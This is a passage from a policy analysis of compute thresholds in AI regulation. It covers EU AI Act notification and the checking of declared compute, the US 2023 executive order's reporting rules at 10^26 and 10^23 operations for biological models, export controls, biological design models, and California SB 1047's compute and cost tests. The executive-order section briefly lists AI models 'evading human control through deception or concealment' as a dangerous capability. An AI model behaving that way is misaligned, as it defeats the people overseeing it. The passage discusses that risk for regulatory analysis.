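The guidelines also leave a gap just below the 10^25 threshold. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.15 × 10^25. The second company added only 28% of the original compute, so under the indicator it is not a provider. The first company's own model remains below the threshold, so it is unclear who, if anyone, would have to notify. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring notification once it is reasonably certain that the combined compute will exceed the threshold, but the guidelines have no such rule for small modifications.

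### When a provider knows that it will cross the threshold

The two-week notification period can begin when it "becomes known" that a model will exceed 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run and, if the estimate is below the threshold, to track their compute in case plans change. A notification should give the total to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the provider calculated it.

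Erben and colleagues examined when a company can know whether a model will cross the threshold. During infrastructure planning, 3 to 12 months before training, the company has only a rough idea of the model's size. One to three months before training, it settles on a design, then runs small experiments to predict the design's performance at full scale. They recommend notification at the next step, when the company commits its chips to a final configuration. By then it can estimate the training compute reliably but has not yet used most of it.

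The study gives two inconsistent estimates of how long before training a company makes its final commitment, a few days to two weeks in one place and three to four weeks in another. The difference matters to a regulator that wants to prepare, because if a company commits only a few days before training and then takes the full two weeks to notify, the notification will arrive after the run has started.

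An early notification also contains little evidence about risk, since there is no model to test. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest further reports after training and when the model is final. A provider that wants to rebut the presumption faces the same difficulty, because it must submit its arguments with the notification. The European Commission accepts forecasts of benchmark results in those arguments, and can reopen a decision if the facts behind it change substantially.

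Some developers may move to continuous training, where they keep updating a model instead of planning a single run. For such cases, Erben and colleagues propose requiring notification when a company commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

### Checking a declared figure

The system relies on providers' own reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check whether reported compute is accurate or whether developers have disclosed all the relevant training runs.

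The easiest check is to compare the estimate based on the chips with the one based on the model's design. Erben and colleagues would require providers to submit both, and would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, since the two usually agree to within a factor of two. Smaller errors are much harder to detect. If a provider declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.8 × 10^25, the discrepancy is no larger than the normal disagreement between methods, but it puts the model below the 10^25 threshold. The provider also supplies the inputs for both estimates, so it could falsify them consistently.

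The AI Office could make its own estimate of a model's training compute from the energy used in training, which providers must document. It could also compare the model's benchmark scores with its declared compute. An unusually good score might mean that the provider under-reported, or that it had found a better training method, so the score would only justify asking more questions.

Cloud providers' records would be more independent evidence. Providers already record which chips a customer rents and for how long, so that they can bill for them. Ansari considers this kind of monitoring possible with current technology, and reports that software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy in tests on ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested how well it works when customers disguise their activity. The records also give only an upper limit on training compute,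 because a customer may use rented chips for several purposes. They are even less useful when a developer owns its data centres or belongs to the same company as the cloud provider.

Chips could eventually count the operations they perform. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, but they are designed to help engineers find faults and are not secure against tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread.

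Whistleblowers may be the best source of information about training runs that a company does not declare at all, since employees know what the chips are doing and what the company has reported. Article 87 extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues recommend secure reporting channels and suggest that the regulator consider whether existing protections are sufficient. Regulators could also keep a map of large computing clusters, using public announcements and, if necessary, satellite images, to see which companies are capable of such a run.

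The Commission's legal powers are strongest against providers it already knows about. According to Erben and colleagues, it is unclear whether the Act allows the Commission to obtain customer data from cloud companies, or to make them identify customers who rent very large amounts of compute, as banks must do under money-laundering rules. New EU legislation could settle both questions, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would still need to enforce the rules abroad or rely on agreements with other governments. Erben and colleagues suggest that, until then, providers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies for records to support their figures. This would help an honest provider prove its total but would not reveal a training run that a company wanted to hide.

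## The 2023 US executive order: reporting at 10^26 operations, and at 10^23 for biology

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023, more than seven months before the EU adopted the AI Act. An executive order gives instructions to federal agencies. It can impose new duties on private companies only if Congress has already given the President the power to do that. In this case the power came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President demand information from industry for national defence. The order used this power to require companies to report on their largest models, but they did not need approval to train or release them.

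### The definition and the interim numbers

Section 3 of the order defines a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model learns from broad data, generally without people labelling the data first. It has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across a wide range of contexts. It also performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks:

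- making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- evading human control through deception or concealment

A model with these abilities meets the definition even if the developer adds safeguards to stop customers from using those abilities. Unlike the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, the order's definition refers to dangerous abilities and does not depend on what competitors have released.

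Section 4.2(b) told the Secretary of Commerce to set, and regularly update, the technical conditions for which models companies had to report. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the training used primarily biological sequence data. Because integer operations counted, a developer could not lower its total by having its chips calculate in whole numbers.

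The interim thresholds did not match the definition well. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations that was excellent at cyberattacks would meet the definition, but its developer would not have to report it. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would be reportable even if tests showed that it was harmless, because the order had no rebuttal procedure like the AI Act's. A biological model could exceed 10^23 operations with narrow training data and far fewer than the tens of billions of parameters in the definition.

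### What companies had to report

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models or showed that they intended to. Companies had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to state who owned and held the model's parameters and how they protected those parameters. They had to report the results of red-teaming (adversarial testing) and any steps taken to make the model safer.

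The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of only those tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

Section 4.2 gave the government no power to stop a training run or a release if a report was alarming. Officials would have had to use another law or persuade the company. The main benefit was advance notice, because companies had to report planned training as well as finished models.

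The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreigner who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The interim test for such a model was again 10^26 operations, but the model also had to be trained on a computing cluster above a certain size. This part of the order relied on the President's emergency economic powers, not on the Defense Production Act.

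### The test for computing clusters

A cluster is a group of machines connected closely enough to work on one training run. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its existence, its location and its total computing power. Under the interim test, a cluster was large if its machines were in a single data centre, had network links of more than 100 gigabits per second, and together had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

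The cluster threshold is set in operations per second, while the model thresholds count total operations. A cluster exactly at the threshold would need about 12 days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations, or 29 days at 40% utilisation. The test therefore covered owners who could train a reportable model in about a month, whether or not they had announced plans to do so. It would also have let officials compare developers' reports with physical hardware.

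The number of chips needed to reach the cluster threshold depends on the number format. A cluster would need about 101,000 H100s at Nvidia's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, and about half as many at the 8-bit peak. The order did not specify which format to use. xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis, which started with about 100,000 H100s in 2024, would be just below the threshold at 16-bit and at almost twice the threshold at 8-bit.

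The cluster test was much less useful for biology. A cluster of 512 H100s would perform 10^23 operations in under six days at the per-chip speed Meta achieved when training Llama 3.1 405B. A reportable cluster would need about 200 times as many chips, so a laboratory could train a reportable biological model on a cluster that nobody had to report.

### The proposed reporting rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security collected the first reports through a mandatory survey, issued on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. On 11 September, it proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal kept the 10^26-operation threshold and left biological models above 10^23 operations to a separate survey.

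Under the proposed rule, companies would notify the bureau each quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations planned for the next six months. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. For example, a company planning a run for August would notify the bureau by 15 April and might have answered the questions by early June. It could then start training without waiting for the bureau's opinion. After filing a notification, a company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this each quarter until it had done so for seven quarters in a row.

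The proposal also specified some rules for counting operations. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third counted as two operations, as in the usual formulas for training compute. Training included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as well as pre-training. But the threshold applied to a "training run", and the proposal did not specify whether successive runs on the same model should be added together. If a developer used 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total would exceed the threshold, though neither stage would alone. The AI Act avoids this problem by referring to cumulative computation.

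For clusters, the bureau proposed raising the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre. It also specified that the peak speed should exclude "sparsity", a mode in which chips skip multiplications by zero and which chip makers use to advertise higher speeds. It did not specify which number format to use when measuring the peak speed.

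The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all well-resourced technology companies, exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It estimated that the new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the survey. It wrote that the 10^26 threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". The rule would thus have affected few companies, and those mostly for models that did not exist yet.

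The choice of legal basis shaped the proposal. The Defense Production Act concerns the ability of American industry to supply the country's defence, so the bureau explained at length that makers of aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software would need reliable AI models, and that officials had to know which models were available, safe and secure enough to use. This argument is coherent, but the bureau would not have needed it under a law written for the safety of AI models. The bureau mentioned misuse by terrorists or hostile states last, although such misuse was central to the order's definition.

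The bureau accepted comments until 11 October 2024. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds. The bureau had not issued a final rule when the AI policy database AGORA recorded the proposal in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the proposal.

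### Which models passed 10^26

The largest models released while the order was in force appear to have used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Outside estimates put Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, at about half that number, and Llama 3.1 405B used less than 40% of it. These estimates are uncertain when developers disclose little, but they agree with the bureau's September 2024 assessment.

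The first model widely thought to have exceeded the threshold is xAI's Grok 3, which outside estimates put at several times 10^26 operations. xAI released it in February 2025, about four weeks after the order was revoked, but Elon Musk, who runs the company, had announced in early January that pre-training was complete. If the estimates are right, xAI crossed the threshold while the order still applied and should have reported the run, since the duty covered training in progress. The reports were confidential, and there is no public record of whether xAI filed one. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released later in February, probably exceeded the threshold too.

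The order therefore provides almost no evidence about how well a 10^26 threshold works. It lasted less than 15 months, and the models it was designed for appeared only at the end of that period. The government received answers to its survey, but outsiders cannot judge whether those answers led officials to discover or prevent anything.

### The same number in export controls

On 13 January 2025, a week before the revocation, the Bureau of Industry and Security went beyond reporting and used the 10^26 figure to restrict exports. Its AI diffusion rule restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of model weights, the parameters of a trained model. The control on weights applied to closed-weight models, whose developers keep the parameters private, if training took more than 10^26 operations. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim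 Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025), the rule took effect on 13 January, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May.

A company that wanted to send such parameters abroad could need an export licence, which the bureau could refuse, whereas the executive order had only required companies to report information. The rule left out open-weight models, since anyone can download their parameters. It could therefore treat two models with the same training compute and abilities differently because one developer had published its model.

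The rule came under separate export regulations, so it survived the revocation of the order. But in May 2025, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the bureau also promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement rule.

State laws later used the 10^26 figure, but the federal government has since tried another approach. President Trump's 2026 Executive Order 14409 calls for classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities to determine whether it is a "covered frontier model", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

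### How large biological models are

A biological sequence is the order of the units in a DNA, RNA or protein molecule, written as a string of letters. A model can learn from these strings much as a language model learns from text, by predicting missing letters or the next ones. It can then estimate the effect of a mutation or generate a new sequence. The executive order gave no reason for setting the threshold for such models at 10^23 operations, but they are much smaller than leading language models, so the main threshold would have missed all of them.

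Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, published soon after the order, covered nearly a hundred models and identified one above the threshold, xTrimoPGLM-100B. This protein model has 100 billion parameters and took about 6 × 10^23 operations to train. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the threshold. xTrimoPGLM came from Tsinghua University and BioMap, a Chinese biotechnology company, so it would have been outside the later proposed rule, which covered only American companies and people or organisations in the United States.

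Several larger models have appeared since. EvolutionaryScale, an American company, announced its protein model ESM3 in June 2024. Evo 2, the Arc Institute's 40-billion-parameter DNA model, was trained on about 9 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). EDEN, a 28-billion-parameter model from Basecamp Research, Nvidia and several universities, was trained on 9.7 trillion tokens, according to *Designing AI-programmable therapeutics with the EDEN family of foundation models* (Munsamy, Ayres and colleagues, 2026).

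| Largest version of the model | First described | Approximate training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo | 2024 | 1.3 × 10^22 | Below |
| xTrimoPGLM | 2023 | 6 × 10^23 | 6 times |
| ESM3 | 2024 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 11 times |
| EDEN | 2026 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 16 times |
| Evo 2 | 2025 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 times |

The figures for Evo, Evo 2 and EDEN are rough estimates from the formula based on parameters and training tokens, but an error of a factor of two would not move any of them across the threshold. Of the models in the table that exceeded 10^23, ESM3 is the only one that an American developer announced while the order was in force. The Arc Institute announced Evo 2 about a month after the revocation, so the model's training had probably passed 10^23 before the order ended.

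Most biological models are far smaller than this. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since around September 2024, including some frontier language models. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Training compute is available for only a small subset, where it ranges from 10^17 to 10^24 operations. To reach 10^23 operations, a model with a billion parameters would have to train on about 17 trillion tokens, nearly twice as many as Evo 2.

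### What biological models can do

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe a hierarchy of distinct biological capabilities: predicting a protein's structure, designing a working protein, and generating a whole genome or constructing a viable organism. A dangerous organism would be harder still to make, because it would probably need several additional traits, such as the ability to spread between hosts and evade the immune system.

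The leading models have moved well up this hierarchy. ESM3 designed a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. EDEN designed enzymes that insert DNA at chosen places in the human genome. It also designed antimicrobial peptides, which are small molecules that kill bacteria, and 97% of them were active in laboratory tests. Researchers have used Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs produced viable phages.

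These results are promising for medicine, and phages do not infect people. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which researchers used AI to design a new human pathogen and confirmed in the laboratory that it worked. They also cite evidence that the viable phage designs stay close to known sequences, and that longer sequences from Evo 2 lack important features of natural genomes. The hazard that the 10^23 threshold was meant to catch is therefore still mostly hypothetical.

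AI also poses more than one kind of biological hazard. Chatbots may help people with less expertise find information, plan experiments and solve laboratory problems. Specialised design tools could instead help skilled people make something worse than what exists in nature. In its comments to the government under the order, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, described this second risk as raising the "ceiling" of harm. The order's main threshold was the one relevant to chatbots, and the biological threshold was aimed at the design tools.

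### Whether 10^23 separates hazardous models from harmless ones

The phage experiments are one reason to doubt that the threshold of 10^23 operations is low enough. Training Evo took about an eighth of that compute, yet researchers used it alongside Evo 2 to design viable phage genomes. If this capability is a step towards a hazard, it appeared below the threshold.

Many specialised tools are also well below the threshold. SecureBio gave the examples of ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion, which help researchers design proteins. Epoch AI found that the leading protein language models, which learn general patterns from sequences, take about ten times as much compute as the leading specialised models. A specialised model can be better at its own task because its developers designed it for that task and gave it more relevant data, such as three-dimensional protein structures.

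Training data can matter more than compute. The Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from Evo 2's training data. According to ScienceBlog, the model did no better than chance on some tasks involving these viruses and produced practically random sequences when prompted for their proteins. Including the viruses could have made the model more hazardous with almost the same training compute.

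When a model's parameters are public, other people can later train it on data its developers left out. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people. The model gained a modest ability to recognise virus variants that evade the immune system. Such fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the original compute, so officials can use a compute threshold to learn that the base model exists, but not to detect later changes in what it can do.

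Epoch AI, whose work often focuses on compute, concludes in its report on the 1,196 models that progress in biological AI seems to depend more on the quantity and quality of data than on compute, and that compute may be even less relevant to capabilities for misuse. This is a judgement, since so few developers publish figures. Some evidence points the other way, as xTrimoPGLM outperformed smaller protein models on most benchmarks, and general protein models have improved greatly as developers have made them larger. But better average performance does not show that models become hazardous at 10^23 operations, and no study discussed here identifies a point at which they do.

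The threshold also depends on the word "primarily", which the order did not define. Epoch AI's earlier analysis gives the example of Galactica, a language model from Meta that took more than 10^23 operations to train. Its training data included protein and DNA databases but was mostly text, so the lower threshold probably did not apply. A model trained with 10^25 operations could learn from all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences and still be trained mostly on text. It might match a smaller model trained only on biological data, but its developer would not have to report it because it took fewer than 10^26 operations.

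The lower threshold applied only to models trained on biological sequences, so it did not cover chemistry models such as one that Chan and colleagues describe. That model worked with small molecules and was built to discover medicines, but researchers redirected it within hours to list tens of thousands of possible toxic molecules.

### Why the EU definition leaves these models out

The European Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models also starts at 10^23 operations, but it covers only models that generate text, speech, images or video, so it probably leaves out Evo 2. The Commission presumably doesn't count DNA sequences as text, even though they are written in letters. Evo 2 also seems to lack the "significant generality" that the AI Act requires. It arguably performs a wide range of tasks, since it predicts the effects of mutations and designs genes and genomes, but all of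 these tasks are in genetics.

The EU's systemic-risk rules apply only to general-purpose models, so a DNA-only model would not fall under them however much compute it used, and the Commission could not designate it as a systemic risk. SB 1047 had no lower threshold for biology, and Governor Newsom warned in his veto message that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered.

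The EU's rules cover a sufficiently general text model that has also learned from biological data, but not a model that has learned only from biological data. The order's lower threshold covered the second kind of model but not the first. A regulator could close both gaps by setting a threshold for the amount of biological data, or for the compute used to train on it, regardless of what else the model had learned. Developers would then have to keep separate records for that part of the training.

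### The case for and against a threshold for one domain

Supporters of a separate threshold can point out that a general one would not cover these models, because the largest biological training runs are still about a hundred times smaller than those of frontier language models. As with language models, a developer can calculate the compute before there is a model to test. A separate threshold would also affect few developers, because a run of 10^24 operations costs millions of dollars.

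A reporting duty could be especially useful in biology because developers rarely document safety work. Epoch AI found safeguards for 95% of frontier language models but for only 1.4% of other biological models. Even a short report would make a developer consider which data to leave out and whether to publish the parameters. Reports on the largest models would also be useful because other researchers may build on those models. About one in five models in Epoch AI's database is a fine-tuned version of another model.

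But the most popular base model weakens this argument. Researchers built 58 of the fine-tuned models on ESM-2, an older family of protein models from Meta, of which even the largest took somewhat less than 10^23 operations to train. A model's popularity depends on whether it is useful, free and small enough to run on ordinary equipment, and the need for a small model favours those below the threshold.

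A reporting system designed for large companies also suits this field poorly. Universities produce most of the publicly documented biological models, and many developers publish their code or parameters. Asking how a developer protects its parameters from theft achieves little if anyone can download them. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of 57 leading biological tools, which found that 61.5% of those classified as potentially dangerous were fully open-source and that a tool's usefulness for misuse did not correlate with its accessibility.

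Opponents also worry that the threshold could hinder useful research. EDEN is above it, and its developers designed it to find new medicines. Reporting is a modest burden for a company that can spend millions of dollars on a training run, but the burden would be harder to justify if the same threshold triggered a licence or a ban. The likely number of reports also matters. Epoch AI's early analysis found that the compute used for biological models had grown eight- to tenfold a year, which would soon have taken many of them past 10^23 operations. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) later found that growth had slowed considerably after 2021.

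Chan and colleagues favour thresholds based on capabilities, with responsibilities shared among everyone involved, including the companies that make DNA to order. A design has to become a physical molecule before it can harm anyone, so these companies can check orders whether the designer used a large model, a small one or none. But many of their checks look for similarity to known hazardous sequences, and can miss AI-designed sequences that work in the same way but look different. The executive order separately asked officials to develop standards for screening orders, and told agencies that fund life-science research to make their grant recipients buy from suppliers that followed them. These provisions applied regardless of how much compute had gone into designing a sequence.

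## California SB 1047: a compute test and a cost test together

SB 1047 would have applied to a new model only if its training exceeded two limits, one on computing operations and one on cost in dollars. Senator Wiener added the dollar limit to reassure startups, and it replaced a clause about what a model could do. The legislature passed the bill in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, partly because it selected models by size and cost.

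### The definition of a covered model

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The developer would have calculated this cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. The bill would not have covered a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations and cost $150 million, or one that took 2 × 10^26 operations and cost $90 million.

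A company could also create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Llama 3.1 405B took less than 10^26 operations to train, so it would not have been a covered model, and a company could have fine-tuned it with another 5 × 10^25 operations without meeting this part of the definition.

The bill is less clear about a model that one company trains with 9 × 10^25 operations and another trains further with 4 × 10^25. The total exceeds 10^26, but the bill has no equivalent of the AI Act's "cumulative" computation. Its definition of a developer, the person who performs the "initial training", suggests that each company would count only its own operations.

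Under SB 1047, the original developer kept some responsibility for "covered model derivatives". These included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Read literally, the definition leaves out a copy fine-tuned for $1 million, unless it was also combined with other software. This is odd, because cheap fine-tuning is an easy way to remove a model's safeguards. The gap may have mattered little in practice, since the original developer still had to test for the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning.

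Wiener added the $10 million limit in August to protect people who work with open-source models. The campaign for the bill explained in its *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that anyone who spent less on fine-tuning would have no obligations, and that no agency could change the limit. Fine-tuning by earlier users would not count towards a later user's total.

### What a developer would have had to do

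Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut down every copy under its control, and adopt a written safety protocol. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill lists these harms:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
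- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity

The bill barred the developer from releasing the model if there was an unreasonable risk of such a harm. It also required the developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to California's Attorney General within 72 hours. The bill used compute and cost to determine which developers had to test their models, and defined the harms they had to prevent by severity.

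One provision extends to models below the thresholds. The full text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) protects employees of a covered model's developer who report that any AI model, covered or not, poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Training cost also determined the largest civil penalties. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. If the compute cost $139 million, the maximum would be $13.9 million for a first violation and $41.7 million for a repeat, apart from any damages. The AI Act's fines can be far larger because they depend on the company's turnover. An earlier version of SB 1047 applied the same percentages to all the model's development costs except labour, according to the Senate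 Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

### From a performance test to a cost test

The bill Wiener introduced in February 2024 had no cost threshold. According to DLA Piper's *California's SB-1047* (2024), it covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that performed about as well as a state-of-the-art one. A developer could not avoid the second test by training more efficiently.

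By May, the performance test compared a model's results on common benchmarks with what a model trained on more than 10^26 operations would have achieved "in 2024". The date mattered because training methods improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training compute every nine months. If that rate continued for three years, a developer in 2027 could match a 2024 model of 10^26 operations with a sixteenth of the compute, about 6 × 10^24 operations, and the performance test would still have covered the newer model.

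MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports critics' concern that the clause would cover more and more small models over time, including models with similar general ability that did worse on every benchmark. Critics also expected many models to pass 10^26 operations soon. A startup could then have come under the bill either by training a model efficiently or by passing that threshold as computing became cheaper.

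Wiener announced the change at a public meeting. He said he was "not looking to cover startups" and wanted the bill to be "light touch", according to Transformer's *Wiener*. Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors, said the bill was meant for the very few companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) removed the performance test and required models to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost.

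Some of the bill's supporters thought this was a serious loss. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called it the "big change that severely weakens SB 1047". The February definition covered models that met either of its two parts, but the June definition required both, so the cost test could only exclude models.

Amendments later in June also removed the bill's exemption for safe models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The exemption had let a developer avoid most of the duties by determining that its model did not have, and would not come close to having, a hazardous capability. Without it, a developer whose model exceeded both thresholds had no equivalent of the AI Act's rebuttal.

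| Version | New models covered | Point at which fine-tuning shifts responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2024 | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | More than 25% of the original model's compute |
| Committee amendments, June 2024 | The same, with a power to change the compute figure from 2027 | At least 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Final text, August 2024 | The same | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |

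The June committee amendments replaced the 25% rule for fine-tuning with a fixed compute threshold. Under the 25% rule, a company modifying a model trained with 10^27 operations would have become responsible for it only if it used more than 2.5 × 10^26 operations. Under the final text, the threshold would have been about an eighth of that. The European Commission later chose a relative threshold of one third for the AI Act.

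### The power to change the compute figure

From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset both compute figures every year, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The figures would have had to reflect technical developments and apply to models that posed a significant risk of critical harm. If the agency had missed the first deadline, the original figures would have stayed in force until it acted.

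The agency had no power over the dollar amounts. Inside Global Tech notes that these would change only with inflation, and the Assembly committee assured critics that only the legislature could alter the $100 million threshold. This limited how far the agency could effectively lower the compute threshold. Suppose 10^26 operations cost $139 million and the agency found that models became dangerous at 10^25. It could lower the compute threshold to 10^25, but a model of that size would cost only about $14 million to train and would still fall outside the bill. At that price, $100 million would buy about 7 × 10^25 operations, so lowering the threshold below that would have no effect. The agency could raise the threshold as far as the evidence justified.

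### Converting operations into dollars

The two thresholds are linked by the price of computing:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, about that of an Nvidia H100 in 16-bit format, performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second at 40% utilisation, or 1.44 × 10^18 per hour. Training a model with just over 10^26 operations therefore takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, this costs about $139 million, so the model is above both thresholds. At any price below about $1.44 per chip-hour, the cost is under $100 million and the same model falls outside the bill.

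The next table shows how the result changes with the chip and the price. Utilisation is 40% throughout.

| Peak speed (operations per second) | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | $3.00 | $208 million | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| 10^15 | $2.00 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^15 | $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 2 × 10^15 | $2.00 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
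| 5 × 10^15 | $4.00 | $56 million | 1.8 × 10^26 |

In the first two rows, the cost test makes no difference, because any model above 10^26 operations also costs more than $100 million. In the other rows, a model can exceed 10^26 operations and still fall outside the definition because it costs too little. The fourth row is roughly an H100 working in 8-bit format, which doubles its peak speed. In practice the saving would be smaller, since developers usually keep some calculations in a more precise format. The last row represents a newer chip that costs twice as much per hour but is five times as fast.

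Using chips more efficiently can keep a model below the cost threshold, just as a lower price can. If a developer reached 60% utilisation on the chip in the second row, 10^26 operations would cost about $93 million. A less skilled competitor at 30% would pay $185 million for the same amount of training, and only the competitor would have a covered model.

Over time, the cost test would probably have come to decide which models the bill covered. If the price of an operation fell by 30% a year, a run that cost $139 million would cost $97 million a year later and $68 million after two years. After five years, $100 million would buy more than 4 × 10^26 operations. Inflation adjustments would also have raised the dollar threshold.

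Whether this is a defect depends on the threshold's purpose. A company that can train a model for $68 million may well be a startup, and Wiener wanted to leave startups alone. But the model has had as much training as one that cost $139 million two years earlier, and lower chip prices don't make it safer.

### What counts as the cost of a model

Under SB 1047, the cost of training a model was the market price of the computation used to train it. This excluded salaries, data and office space, and apparently also failed runs and early experiments, since they are not part of the finished model's training. A company that owned its chips would use the rental price, so its figure would be about the same as that of a company that rented the same kind of chip for the same training.

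The "average market price" is also hard to determine, because the bill did not specify the type of chip, the length of the rental or the kind of cloud company. In 2024, an H100 could cost about $2 an hour from a specialist provider and several times as much at the list prices of the largest cloud companies. A run of 69.4 million chip-hours would cost $97 million at $1.40 an hour and $104 million at $1.50. The bill let developers assess the price themselves, as long as the assessment was reasonable, so a developer near the $100 million threshold could probably have chosen whether its costs exceeded it.

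The best-known training cost is the roughly $5.6 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for its V3 model in December 2024. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure covers the final training run but not earlier research and experiments. Many news reports treated it as the cost of creating the model, which was certainly higher. Buying the 2,048 H800s used to train V3 would have cost about $61 million, at an assumed $30,000 per chip. Still, $5.6 million would have been close to the right figure under SB 1047, because DeepSeek's method was almost the same as the bill's. Training V3 also took about 3 × 10^24 operations, far below the compute threshold.

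The estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4 vary even more. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the final training run used up about $40 million worth of hardware and energy, and that buying all the hardware would have cost about $800 million. Stanford University's AI Index estimated the training cost at about $78 million, based on cloud prices. These estimates can all be right because they measure different things. The $78 million estimate would have been the relevant one under SB 1047.

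Staff and experiments can cost more than the final run. In the same 2024 study, Epoch AI attributed 29 to 49% of the development cost of several leading models to research staff. It later estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, mostly on experiments and unreleased models. A law that counted these costs would cover more companies, but someone would have to decide which experiments belonged to which model.

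### What frontier models cost to train

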